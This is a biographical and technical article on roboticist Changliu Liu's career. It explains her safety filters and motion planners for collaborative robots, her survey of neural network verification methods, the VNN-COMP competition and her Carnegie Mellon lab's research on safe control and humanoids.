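# Changliu Liu: a career in robot safety, from Berkeley control theory to Carnegie Mellon's Intelligent Control Lab

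## Education at Tsinghua and doctoral research at Berkeley

Changliu Liu is a control engineer and roboticist who leads the Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, where she is an associate professor in the Robotics Institute. She designs controllers that let robots work close to people without hurting them, and develops methods for proving that a neural network's outputs stay within stated limits. She began the work on controllers during her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley.

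Liu earned bachelor's degrees in mechanical engineering and economics from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012. At Berkeley she earned a master's degree in mechanical engineering in 2014 and a doctorate in 2017. She also earned a master's degree in mathematics, in 2015 according to the biography on the Intelligent Control Lab's *Professor Changliu Liu* page, or in 2016 according to the profile accompanying a poster abstract by Liu (2017), *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*. She won the Chinese National Scholarship in 2010 and the Berkeley fellowship in 2012. The fellowship, the car-parts maker Denso and the robot maker FANUC helped pay for her doctoral research. Denso was interested in automated driving, and Trong-Duy Nguyen of its American subsidiary co-wrote Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), *The Robustly-Safe Automated Driving System for Enhanced Active Safety*. FANUC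 paid for work on motion planning.

Her adviser was Masayoshi Tomizuka, who joined Berkeley in 1974 with a new doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The American Automatic Control Council's *Masayoshi Tomizuka* page lists machine tools, disk drives, vehicles and robots among his research subjects. In 2018 he received a career prize for control research, and in his acceptance speech, printed on the council's *Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award* page, he put the number of PhDs from his group at about 120. Liu did her doctoral work in the group's Mechanical Systems Control laboratory. Tomizuka said in the speech that robot control had been a major topic there since he persuaded an early student, Roberto Horowitz, to try adaptive control on robots, and that the current emphasis was on efficiency and safety when robots and people interact, both of which Liu's thesis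 work addresses.

### The robot outside its cage

Factories normally keep industrial robots in metal cages. Around 2013, some carmakers began to remove the cages because a robot and a worker together can do jobs that neither does well alone. *SERoCS* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes one such job at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a worker holds a car door's insulation in place while a robot arm spreads it and glues it down. Before the plant used robots for this task, workers had to rotate off it after an hour or two to prevent elbow strain.

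Robots of this kind, built to work near people without a cage, are called collaborative robots, or cobots. Most cobots then on the market protected people by shutting down when they predicted a collision and by softening the impact if one happened anyway. Liu and colleagues called these mechanisms "very primitive". A robot that stops whenever somebody comes near gets little done, and softening an impact does not prevent it. The alternative is a robot that keeps working and steers around the person.

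In control theory, the state is the set of numbers that describe a robot and its surroundings at one moment. For a robot arm beside a worker, the state includes the angle and speed of every joint and the positions and speeds of the worker's hands. The control input is what the controller commands, such as an acceleration for each joint. The safe set contains all the states that count as safe, such as those in which every part of the arm is at least 20 cm from the worker.

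Being in the safe set at one instant is not enough. An arm that is 21 cm from a hand and rushing towards it satisfies the distance limit, and will break it a moment later whatever the motors do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, therefore distinguishes between the states that satisfy the limit now and the smaller collection of states from which the controller can go on satisfying it for all time. (The article keeps the name "safe set" for the smaller collection; Liu and Tomizuka use it for the larger one.)

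A safety filter keeps the robot out of states from which no command can keep it safe. It passes a planned command through if the command is safe and otherwise changes it only as much as safety requires. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls this "minimally invasive" and adds that a practical filter should also bring the robot back from an unsafe state and run in real time.

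### A slow planner beside a fast one

The Robot Safe Interaction System combined Liu's doctoral work. *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (Liu and Tomizuka, 2018) presents it as a complete design for an industrial arm. Sensors estimate the state, a planner computes a motion, and a low-level controller carries it out. The paper's running example is a two-jointed arm that hands a workpiece to a person's left hand while keeping clear of the right hand. The planner must minimise the sum of the arm's distance from the left hand and the effort of its joints, while respecting the joints' limits and keeping every point of the arm at least a minimum distance from the right hand.

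This is hard to solve in real time for two reasons. Nobody can predict a hand's path for long, and a planner that allows for every place the hand might be a few seconds from now soon has hardly any room left for the arm. The calculation is also slow because obstacles give the problem an awkward geometry.

To handle the uncertainty, Liu and Tomizuka ran two planners in parallel. The long-term planner handles efficiency. It computes a path for the whole movement from one rough forecast of where the person will go, ignoring the error in that forecast. The short-term planner handles safety. It runs far more often, plans only a short time ahead, and accounts for the uncertainty, which stays small over that period. The robot follows the long-term path as long as that path avoids every place the person could reach. When it doesn't, the short-term planner makes a detour, and the next long-term plan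 replaces the old one. Liu and Tomizuka compare the slow planner to deliberate thinking and the fast one to a reflex.

The forecast uses a simple model that represents the person's movement as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the robot. The system adjusts the weights as new measurements arrive.

The planners could easily conflict. If the slow one planned a path at exactly the minimum distance, the fast one would keep overriding it. Liu and Tomizuka therefore gave the slow planner an extra margin, so that the fast one doesn't change its plan when the forecast is correct. They did not prove that the combination is stable, and they list this as an open question.

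An earlier version from 2016 left people out of the long-term plan. This reduced computation, since the system could compute the plan in advance, but the robot could get stuck because dodging a person step by step, without a view of the whole route, can lead into a dead end. Including people in the long-term plan required a planner fast enough to replan every time they moved.

### The convex feasible set algorithm

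The slower of the two planners uses the convex feasible set algorithm, or CFS, from Liu, Lin and Tomizuka (2017), *The Convex Feasible Set Algorithm for Real Time Optimization in Motion Planning*. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the objective function is bowl-shaped and the permitted set is convex, the optimisation is easy, because a solver that keeps going downhill ends at the best permitted point. An obstacle makes the set of permitted paths non-convex, because a path may pass it on the left or on the right, but the average of the two runs through it.

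CFS replaces the hard problem with a series of convex ones:

1. Write the path as a list of points, one for each time step, and start from a guess. The guess may be a straight line that cuts through obstacles.
2. For each point r on the path and each obstacle, compute the distance d(r) to the obstacle (negative if r is inside it) and the direction ∇d(r) in which that distance grows fastest. Then allow only those new positions x for which d(r) + ∇d(r)·(x − r) ≥ 0. This draws a straight boundary and rules out everything on the obstacle's side of it.
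3. Find the cheapest path that respects all these boundaries. Together they form a corridor that is convex at each time step, so a standard solver can do this quickly.
4. Take the result as the new guess and repeat until the path or its cost hardly changes.

One of the paper's illustrations has a square obstacle with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a path point at (−1.5, −1.5). The nearest part of the obstacle is the corner at (−1, −1). The boundary runs through that corner at a right angle to the line from the point, and the allowed region is every position whose coordinates add up to −2 or less. This excludes some free space, such as the area above the square, but the allowed region certainly contains no obstacle. That is because the distance to a convex obstacle is a convex function, which never falls below its tangent, so wherever the straight-line estimate in step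 2 is zero or more, the true distance is too.

Liu and colleagues proved that the sequence of paths converges to a local optimum, a path that small changes cannot improve. The proof requires a smooth and strictly convex cost function and a first guess around which some corridor exists. If the obstacles are convex and do not touch one another, any first guess will do. The method does not guarantee the best path overall. If the first guess goes left around an obstacle, the method may never find a lower-cost path to the right.

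They tested the algorithm in simulation on a mobile robot that had to cross a plane with three obstacles, and compared it with two general-purpose methods, sequential quadratic programming and the interior point method. All three methods ran in C++.

| Method | Time, 100-point path | Final cost | Time, 50-point path | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 74.4 ms | 1358.9 | 23.7 ms | 1458.2 |
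| Interior point | 2.9 s | 1341.7 | 390 ms | 1275.1 |
| Sequential quadratic programming | 47.3 s | 1347.6 | 3.4 s | 1308.3 |

CFS is much faster because it needs fewer rounds (18 on the longer path, against 306 and 123) and does less work in each. Its final path cost was about 1% higher than the interior point method's on the longer path and 14% higher on the shorter one, where it settled in a different local optimum. For a robot near a person this is probably a good trade-off, since having a decent path now matters more than having a better one in three seconds. In these tests the CFS path was also free of collisions from the first round on, so in an emergency the robot could stop the calculation early and still have a usable path.

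### The safe set algorithm

The short-term planner is a safety filter, the safe set algorithm or SSA, which Liu and Tomizuka first published in 2014. It rests on a safety index, written φ: a function of the state that becomes zero or positive when danger is near. For an arm and a person Liu and Tomizuka use

φ = D − d² − k·ḋ

where d is the distance between the two, ḋ is the rate at which d changes (negative while the gap is closing), and D and k are positive constants. D must be larger than the square of the minimum distance. The rule is that whenever φ is zero or more, the control input must make it fall at a rate of at least η, a small positive margin. While φ is negative the filter imposes nothing.

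The limit concerns only distance, but the index φ also includes speed because the controller commands accelerations. An acceleration changes the speed first and the distance afterwards. Including speed in φ lets the command affect φ's rate of change immediately, so the filter can use the command to control φ. The speed term also makes the filter intervene earlier when the approach is faster.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the minimum distance be 0.2 m, with D = 0.05, k = 0.1 and η = 0.1. Suppose the person is 0.3 m away and the gap is closing at 0.5 m/s. Then

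φ = 0.05 − 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.01

which is above zero, so the filter acts. The rate of change of φ is −2·d·ḋ − k·a, where a is the relative acceleration away from the person. With these numbers it comes to 0.3 − 0.1·a. The rule demands that this be −0.1 or less, and so a must be at least 4 m/s². Braking at that rate would stop the approach in an eighth of a second, with the gap still at about 27 cm. If nothing moves at the same distance of 0.3 m, φ = 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04 and the filter does nothing.

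The limit holds because keeping φ at or below zero means keeping ḋ at or above (D − d²)/k. With the same numbers, that bound reaches zero when d equals the square root of D, about 22 cm, so the gap can't shrink any further and the robot never gets as close as 20 cm.

The 4 m/s² is the robot's acceleration relative to the person. If the person might be accelerating towards the robot at 1 m/s², the robot has to accelerate away at 5 m/s². SSA therefore uses a bound on human movement and considers commands that satisfy the rule in the worst case within that bound. Among these, it chooses the one closest to the long-term planner's command. For a given state, the rule is a linear inequality in the control input, so finding this command is a small convex problem.

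The guarantee holds only if the motors can produce the acceleration the rule requires. If the arm in the example could manage only 3 m/s², no permitted command would exist. D and k therefore have to suit the robot's physical limits. Finding an index that does is called safety index synthesis, part of a line of research that the Intelligent Control Lab's *Research Overview* traces back to the doctoral work on SSA. A smaller problem is that the rule switches on and off abruptly at φ = 0, which can make a robot oscillate when its controller works in discrete steps. Hsien-Chung Lin, Liu and others smoothed the switch in a 2017 paper.

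The original SSA also did not account for how uncertainty about a person changes during an encounter. Liu and Tomizuka's *Safe Exploration* (2015) added an online estimate of that uncertainty, and in simulation the robot acted to reduce it, much as people do with one another. Other groups had developed similar filters using different methods. Wei and Liu's *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* later grouped the safety index, the potential function and the barrier function together, because the controller must keep the value of each one low.

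### Trials with a virtual arm and a real one

To avoid putting a person next to an untested robot, Liu and Tomizuka built two platforms that keep people and robots apart. On one, a person stands in front of a screen showing a simulated six-jointed arm, while a Kinect depth camera feeds the person's movements into the simulation. In a trial on this platform, the arm only had to hold its resting position and stay at least 0.2 m from the person, and it received a new command every 0.1 s. The trial used no long-term planner, only SSA and a controller that returned the arm to its resting position.

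The arm backed away as the person approached and returned as the person left. Without the filter, the distance between them would have been below 0.2 m from time step 30 to 110, about eight seconds. With the filter, it stayed above that limit throughout. The filter was already changing commands at step 22, about 0.8 seconds before the breach would have started. On a laptop, solving for the command took 0.4 ms on average and computing the constraint took 3.9 ms, most of it spent finding the distance between arm and body, so both fit easily into a 100 ms step. The published curves come from one run with an arm that had no work to do, so they give little evidence of how much the filter reduces efficiency.

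The other platform used a real arm, a six-axis FANUC LR Mate 200iD/7L, and a dummy in place of the person. The arm had to pick up a workpiece and put it in a target box while people, standing at a distance, moved another box as an obstacle. The target box corresponds to the left hand in the earlier example, and the obstacle to the right hand. One computer ran CFS, and a second ran the safety filter, which took less than 1 ms once compiled in C.

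CFS took 0.341 s on average to compute a plan, compared with 3.726 s for sequential quadratic programming and 2.384 s for the interior point method. To reach that speed, Liu and Tomizuka had to limit each plan to at most six time steps. Building the convex problem took 98.1% of the time, most of it spent computing derivatives numerically, and solving it took the other 1.9%. A hand can move far in a third of a second, so the planner is paired with a filter that can check the command hundreds of times in that interval.

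The arm avoided the obstacle in several phases of the task. It sometimes followed the long-term plan exactly, but at other times the filter had to alter the plan because the planner had assumed that the obstacle would keep a constant speed, and the people moving it varied that speed. For this platform, the paper includes computing times and photographs of the motion but, unlike for the virtual trial, no record of distances. The test is therefore better evidence that the system runs on real hardware than that it keeps a given distance from the obstacle.

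Liu and Tomizuka acknowledge that safety holds only under certain assumptions about how people behave. The bound on human movement excludes behaviour of negligible probability, and for the planar arm the proof also assumes that the hand stays away from the robot's base. A person can always deliberately collide with an arm that is bolted to the floor. Liu and Tomizuka therefore recommend adding their system to the mechanical protections that cobots already have, so that any collision that still happens does little harm.

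### From the thesis to the book

Liu and colleagues also used the same pair of planners for automated driving in the project with Denso. They simulated a car on a freeway and in a parking lot, among other vehicles and pedestrians, and let people control some of the others to test how the car responded in real time.

For factory robots, SERoCS extended the Robot Safe Interaction System with the help of three more members of Tomizuka's group, Te Tang, Hsien-Chung Lin and Yujiao Cheng. It kept the two planners and added a learned model of what the worker is trying to do and a library of skills the robot learns from demonstrations. In Liu and colleagues' example, the robot stays clear while a worker fits two parts together, then recognises that the next step needs a tool and hands it to the worker.

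Liu's 2017 doctoral thesis was titled *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*. She reused the title for a 256-page book written with Tang, Lin and Tomizuka and published by CRC Press in September 2019. The book combines the work on safety and fast planning in one framework with imitation of human demonstrations, adaptation to new environments and the resolution of conflicts between robots and people. It applies the framework to assembly work and to traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars. By then Liu was at Carnegie Mellon, and the book's library record lists Tang and Lin at FANUC's research laboratory in Union City, California.

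## The Stanford year and work on verifying neural networks

Liu spent 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, before she started at Carnegie Mellon in January 2019. At Stanford she began working on a second subject, methods for proving what a neural network will and will not do. She worked with Tomer Arnon, Christopher Lazarus, Christopher Strong, Mykel Kochenderfer and Clark Barrett. Kochenderfer and Barrett had co-written a 2017 paper on Reluplex, one of the first such methods. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field and compared its main methods. Stanford's automotive research centre paid for part of the work.

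Liu's work on verifying neural networks follows from her work on safe control. SSA, the safety filter from her doctorate, relies on measurements of where the person is and a model of how the robot moves. If a neural network supplies either of these, the filter's guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. For example, if a network reports that a hand is half a metre away when it is really 20 cm away, the filter will classify the planned command as safe and let it through. Liu's graduate course on provably safe robots, which the Intelligent Control Lab lists from autumn 2019 onwards, therefore covers both the design of safe controllers and the verification of networks.

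Engineers usually check a network by running it on many sample inputs, but they can't run it on every possible input. Trying every combination of 100 values per input on a network with five inputs takes ten billion runs, and leaves every point in between unchecked. A network that takes a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Networks that do well on a large sample can still fail elsewhere, and an attacker can search for inputs that make them fail.

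### The problem and a small example

Neural network verification covers a whole set of inputs rather than a sample. The user specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the task is to prove that for every x in X, the network's output f(x) lies in Y. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y might contain every output that gives the correct label the highest score. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, X might contain all situations in which the other aircraft is far away, and Y might contain the outputs that advise no turn.

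Most of the methods in the survey apply to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is never more than 0.6.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. Since x lies in [0, 1], h₁ does too. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. The lowest bound on y is 0 − 0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0, which puts y in [−0.5, 1]. That range extends above 0.6, so the result is inconclusive. The bounds are loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x. An output of 1 would need x to be 1 for the first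 unit and at most 0.5 for the second.

Splitting the input at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds.

The second half of this proof uses the formulas for h₁ and h₂, not just their bounds. Plain interval arithmetic on [0.5, 1] still gives an upper bound of 1. It can prove the property there only if the interval is split into pieces no wider than 0.1.

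### Reachability, optimization and search

A verification method is sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since in the example it fails to verify a network that satisfies the property. All the methods in the survey are sound, at least as Liu and her co-authors implemented them, but only some are complete.

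The survey sorts the methods by three ideas. Reachability methods pass the whole input set through the network layer by layer and check whether the resulting output set fits inside Y. Interval arithmetic does this with boxes. ExactReach tracks the exact shape as a collection of polytopes (many-dimensional polygons), whose number can grow exponentially with each layer. Ai2 uses simpler shapes that are slightly too large, which makes it faster but incomplete.

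Optimization methods look for the input that comes closest to breaking the property, or breaks it by the most. In the example, they would maximise h₁ − h₂. This is difficult because the graph of a ReLU has a bend. MIPVerify handles the bend exactly, with an extra variable for each undecided ReLU that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Other methods relax the problem and let h₂ lie anywhere in the triangle between the bent graph and the straight line joining its ends. Here, that means h₂ is at least 0, at least x − 0.5 and at most x/2. The largest possible y is then 0.5, so the relaxation proves the property without any splitting. In a deeper network, each layer can add slack, and the final bound may be too loose to be useful.

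Search methods split the problem into cases and use reachability or optimization on each one. ReluVal repeatedly splits the input range in half, while Reluplex takes one undecided ReLU at a time and checks both the case where it is on and the case where it is off.

Exact methods take a lot of computation because they have to try the cases. In the example, x is never negative, so the first unit is never off. Only one ReLU is undecided, which leaves two cases. Ten undecided ReLUs can give 1,024 cases. The aircraft network that researchers often use as a test has 300 ReLUs, which can give more than 10⁹⁰ cases if all of them are undecided. Good methods rule out most cases in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

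### What the comparison found

Liu and her co-authors wrote their own version of each method and ran them all on the same problems. One test used three networks that recognise handwritten digits, with two, four and six hidden layers. The methods had to prove that each network would still classify 25 images correctly under two sizes of disturbance, a total of 150 properties. Each method had up to 2,500 seconds per property. Four complete methods, ExactReach, Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal, did not finish any of the properties within that time. The fastest methods failed to prove many of the properties that held.

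A second test used an early version of the aircraft network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. The researchers checked whether the network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. To make the task easier, they fixed three of the five inputs.

| Method | Complete? | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvDual | No | 0.0004 s | Holds |
| Duality | No | 0.05 s | Holds |
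| MaxSens | No | 0.44 s | Violated (wrong) |
| Reluplex | Yes | 2,911 s | Holds |
| MIPVerify | Yes | More than 24 h | None |
| ExactReach | Yes | More than 24 h | None |

The survey concludes that complete methods take longer, and that incomplete methods are the practical choice for larger networks. The table supports this, though it also shows that one fast method can be right and another wrong on the same problem. The times are a weaker guide to the speed of the original tools, because Liu and colleagues wrote their versions to be easy to read rather than fast.

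They also measured how tightly different methods bound each ReLU in a digit-recognition network with ten layers of 20 units. Interval arithmetic took about 0.0001 seconds and gave the loosest bounds. Planet, which solves a small optimization problem for every unit, gave the tightest and took 30 seconds. ConvDual's bounds were nearly as tight as Planet's and took about 0.001 seconds. The researchers were surprised to find that ConvDual's bounds were identical to those of one version of Ai2, since the two methods come from different families.

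### From teaching code to a working toolbox

The code used for the comparison is a free Julia package called NeuralVerification.jl. According to the Intelligent Control Lab's news page, a paper on it won the best applied paper award at a 2019 workshop on debugging machine learning. Liu and her colleagues taught the package at Stanford that June and put a tutorial online. The package works best alongside the survey, since it implements each algorithm in the text in a few dozen lines of code.

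Its successor aims at practical use. Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024), in *ModelVerification.jl*, presented a toolbox that Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon built to handle more kinds of network, including convolutional networks for images and neural ordinary differential equations, which describe continuous change over time. The first author, Tianhao Wei, had helped with the code for the survey. Every method in the toolbox follows the same loop:

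1. Take a piece of the input set and compute bounds on the network's output for it.
2. If the bounds prove the property, discard the piece. If an input breaks the property, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, cut the piece in two and put both halves back in the queue.

The user can separately choose how to order the pieces, cut them and compute the bounds. The toolbox also accepts an input set containing every blend of a few given images, which is useful for fog, rain or shadow because these change many pixels together.

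In one test, the group placed a black square of 6 by 6 pixels at random on 100 small photographs and checked whether two image classifiers still gave the same answers. The toolbox gave a definite result for every image. The smaller classifier, with 112,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), passed the check for 54 images, and all 100 checks took 94 seconds. The larger one, with 123,000 parameters, passed for 72 images, and its checks took 1,086 seconds. Although the two networks have nearly the same number of parameters, the larger has nine convolutional layers and the smaller has five.

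The group also tested one property from the aircraft benchmark on 45 small networks. ModelVerification.jl took 3.3 seconds on average, against 8.4 seconds for α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool at the time. The result is good, but the test was narrow, and Wei and colleagues took the other tools' times from a 2023 competition.

### The competition

Liu helped to found that competition, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which grew out of a 2019 workshop and first ran in 2020. She wrote the report on the 2021 edition with Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, and the three also worked on the reports for 2022 and 2023. She is not an author of the 2024 report, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, or of those since. The VNN-COMP website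 lists Johnson and Bak as general chairs for 2026 and does not list Liu on the committee, though she helped to organize a half-day class on the competition in Singapore in January 2026.

Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of networks and properties with a time limit for every problem. Participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. The organizers then run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, teams had to choose their tools' settings before they saw the final problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

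A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Often nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property, and the organizers run the network on that input. This catches a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so some benchmarks include problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples.

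The newest edition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main ranking. ModelVerification.jl did not enter. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won again, solving 3,164 of the problems. It combines the survey's reachability and search methods by computing straight-line bounds for each unit on a graphics processor and splitting the cases that remain undecided. Vibecheck, which Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, finished close behind.

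| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | Residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | Convolutional | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
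| Traffic signs | Binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| ViT (images) | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

Three tools solved every problem on the aircraft networks, which had been too hard for several of the survey's complete methods. α,β-CROWN also proved properties of VGGNet16, a network with 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and the same tool solved only three-fifths of their problems. Transformers multiply internal values together and use functions more complicated than ReLUs, both of which make them harder to bound. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tools had more time for the VGGNet16 problems, some of which change only a single pixel, and the transformer benchmark leaves out problems that a simple method can solve.

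ACT's result on the transformers is hard to interpret. The tool, from the University of New South Wales, finished tenth overall and reported proofs for all 200 problems. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

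On the traffic-sign networks, whose internal values are mostly limited to +1 and −1, all 36 of the winner's solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. For text, the tools checked only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that reads a language model's output, not the language model itself.

Liu's group contributed a benchmark closer to robotics, called cersyve. Its networks are learned safety certificates, which do a similar job to a safety index, and the tools must check them over every state in a bounded region, not just near a few samples. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six. Three simpler tools found the same six errors but could not prove any certificate correct. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six state variables. An arm with six joints has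 twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and modeling a person nearby would add more.

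## The Intelligent Control Lab: people, funding and research on safe control

Liu joined Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in January 2019 and set up the Intelligent Control Lab there. That year FANUC gave the lab an LR Mate 200iD/7L, the same model of robot arm she and Tomizuka had tested with a dummy at Berkeley. Amazon paid for an early project on planning robot motion around people.

In 2022 the US National Science Foundation gave Liu a CAREER award, its most prestigious grant for early-career researchers, worth nearly $745,000. According to the CMU Robotics Institute, the award funds a framework that gets the best performance out of a robot while safety is manageable, prepares for unavoidable failures, and learns from past mistakes. Liu's education partners are the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Institute, the Girls of Steel robotics programme and Choate Rosemary Hall, a private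 school whose students had visited the lab in 2019. The partnership provides internships and aims to involve a wider range of people in the research. The foundation also helped fund the lab's later work on humanoids and language models.

Ten students have completed doctorates in the lab, the first of them in 2023.

| Graduate | Defence | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Jaskaran Grover | 2023 | Identifying and controlling multi-robot systems |
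| Weiye Zhao | 2023 | Safety index synthesis, safe reinforcement learning |
| Tianhao Wei | 2024 | Neural network verification, safe control |
| Abulikemu Abuduweili | 2025 | Motion prediction, generative models |
| Simin Liu | 2025 | Safe control, certified computer vision |
| Ravi Pandya | 2025 | Robots that influence people safely |
| Rui Chen | 2026 | Adaptive safety indices, humanoid safety |
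| Tairan He (co-adviser Guanya Shi) | 2026 | Agile humanoid movement |
| Hanjiang Hu | 2026 | Verified safety certificates, language-model safety |
| Ruixuan Liu | 2026 | Robotic assembly, collaboration with people |

Grover's subject comes from the title of his thesis proposal, and the others' subjects come from papers on the Intelligent Control Lab's publication list. On that list, Liu's most frequent Carnegie Mellon co-authors from outside her group are Andrea Bajcsy, on interaction between people and robots; Jiaoyang Li, on coordinating several robot arms; Jun-Yan Zhu and Deva Ramanan, on generating brick structures from text; and Sebastian Scherer and Eunsuk Kang, on collision avoidance for aircraft.

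### Choosing an index that the motors can obey

SSA, the safety filter from Liu's doctorate, works only if the robot can always produce the acceleration that its safety index requires. The one-dimensional example with D = 0.05 and η = 0.1 shows how to check this. Suppose the robot can accelerate away from the person at no more than 3 m/s². If the gap closes at speed v, the index reaches zero at the distance d = √(D + k·v), where the filter requires an acceleration of (2·d·v + η)/k.

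At 0.5 m/s, k = 0.1 makes the filter act at a distance of 32 cm and require an acceleration of about 4.2 m/s², which the robot cannot produce. With k = 0.2, the filter acts at 39 cm and requires about 2.4 m/s², which the robot can produce. But at 1 m/s, even k = 0.2 requires 5.5 m/s². Raising k to 0.6 reduces this to 2.9 m/s². The required acceleration grows with speed and, at any given speed, is highest when the index reaches zero, so k = 0.6 works in every state in which the gap closes at 1 m/s or less. However, at 1 m/s the robot now starts to give way at 81 cm instead of 50 cm, so it gets less done near people.

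One formula covers every state in this example, but nobody can try every combination of values for the twelve state variables of a six-jointed arm. Safety index synthesis is the search for constants such that, in every state where the index is zero or more, some command within the robot's limits makes the index fall fast enough. Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, turned this into a problem in algebra. They use polynomial inequalities to describe the states in which no permitted command is strong enough. The constants work if these inequalities have no solution. According to a theorem called the Positivstellensatz, that is true exactly when a certain identity built from sums of squares exists. A sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is at least 1 for every x, and no sampling is necessary.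 A computer can search for the identity and the index's constants together, solving for a finite number of coefficients instead of checking infinitely many states.

The group tested the method on robot arms and ground vehicles. In *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023), Rui Chen, Zhao and Liu then allowed for command limits that change with the state. In their simulation, a unicycle (a simple steered vehicle) completed its runs without a violation. *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) describes how to adjust the constants while the robot is running, when its physical parameters change.

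*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the lab, points out that these programs grow quickly with the number of state variables. A neural network can replace the formula for larger systems, but training enforces the condition only at sampled states, so the network then needs verification. Liu combined her two lines of research in a 2025 paper with Yujie Yang and others. She trained such networks, searched for states where they failed, and trained them again with the help of a verifier. The method produced verified networks for all nine of the paper's control tasks, and the cersyve benchmark comes from those tasks.

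### Learning by trial and error without a collision

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and learns from rewards, and some of those actions may be dangerous. A filter could protect the robot during training, but SSA needs equations for its motion, which are often unavailable. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025, replaced the equations with a simulator that takes a state and a command and returns the next state. The filter works like this at every step:

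1. Take the command that the learning program proposes and simulate it for one step.
2. Compute the safety index in the resulting state. If it is zero or less, or has fallen by at least η, pass the command through.
3. Otherwise, search outwards from the proposed command in several directions until a safe command turns up, and use one that stays close to the original.

A separate rule sets the index's constants based on the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and turning. The proof applies to robots that move in a plane and can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within those limits. It represents both the robots and the obstacles as circles.

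On Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks, the algorithm had no safety violations and earned 95% (± 9%) of the reward of the leading safe-learning methods. This is a strong result for a method that needs no equations, but the method needs an accurate simulator. Its guarantee applies to a real robot only as far as the simulator matches that robot.

### SPARK and the humanoids

A humanoid is harder to protect than a robot arm on a bench because its arms, waist and legs all affect where every part of it ends up, and it has to avoid hitting itself as well as other things. SPARK, the lab's free toolkit for this, lets users combine a robot, a task and a safety filter and run them in simulation or on a real machine. In *SPARK*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the toolkit to compare five filters on a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid a little over four feet tall. A run succeeded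 if the robot reached its goal within 200 steps without a collision.

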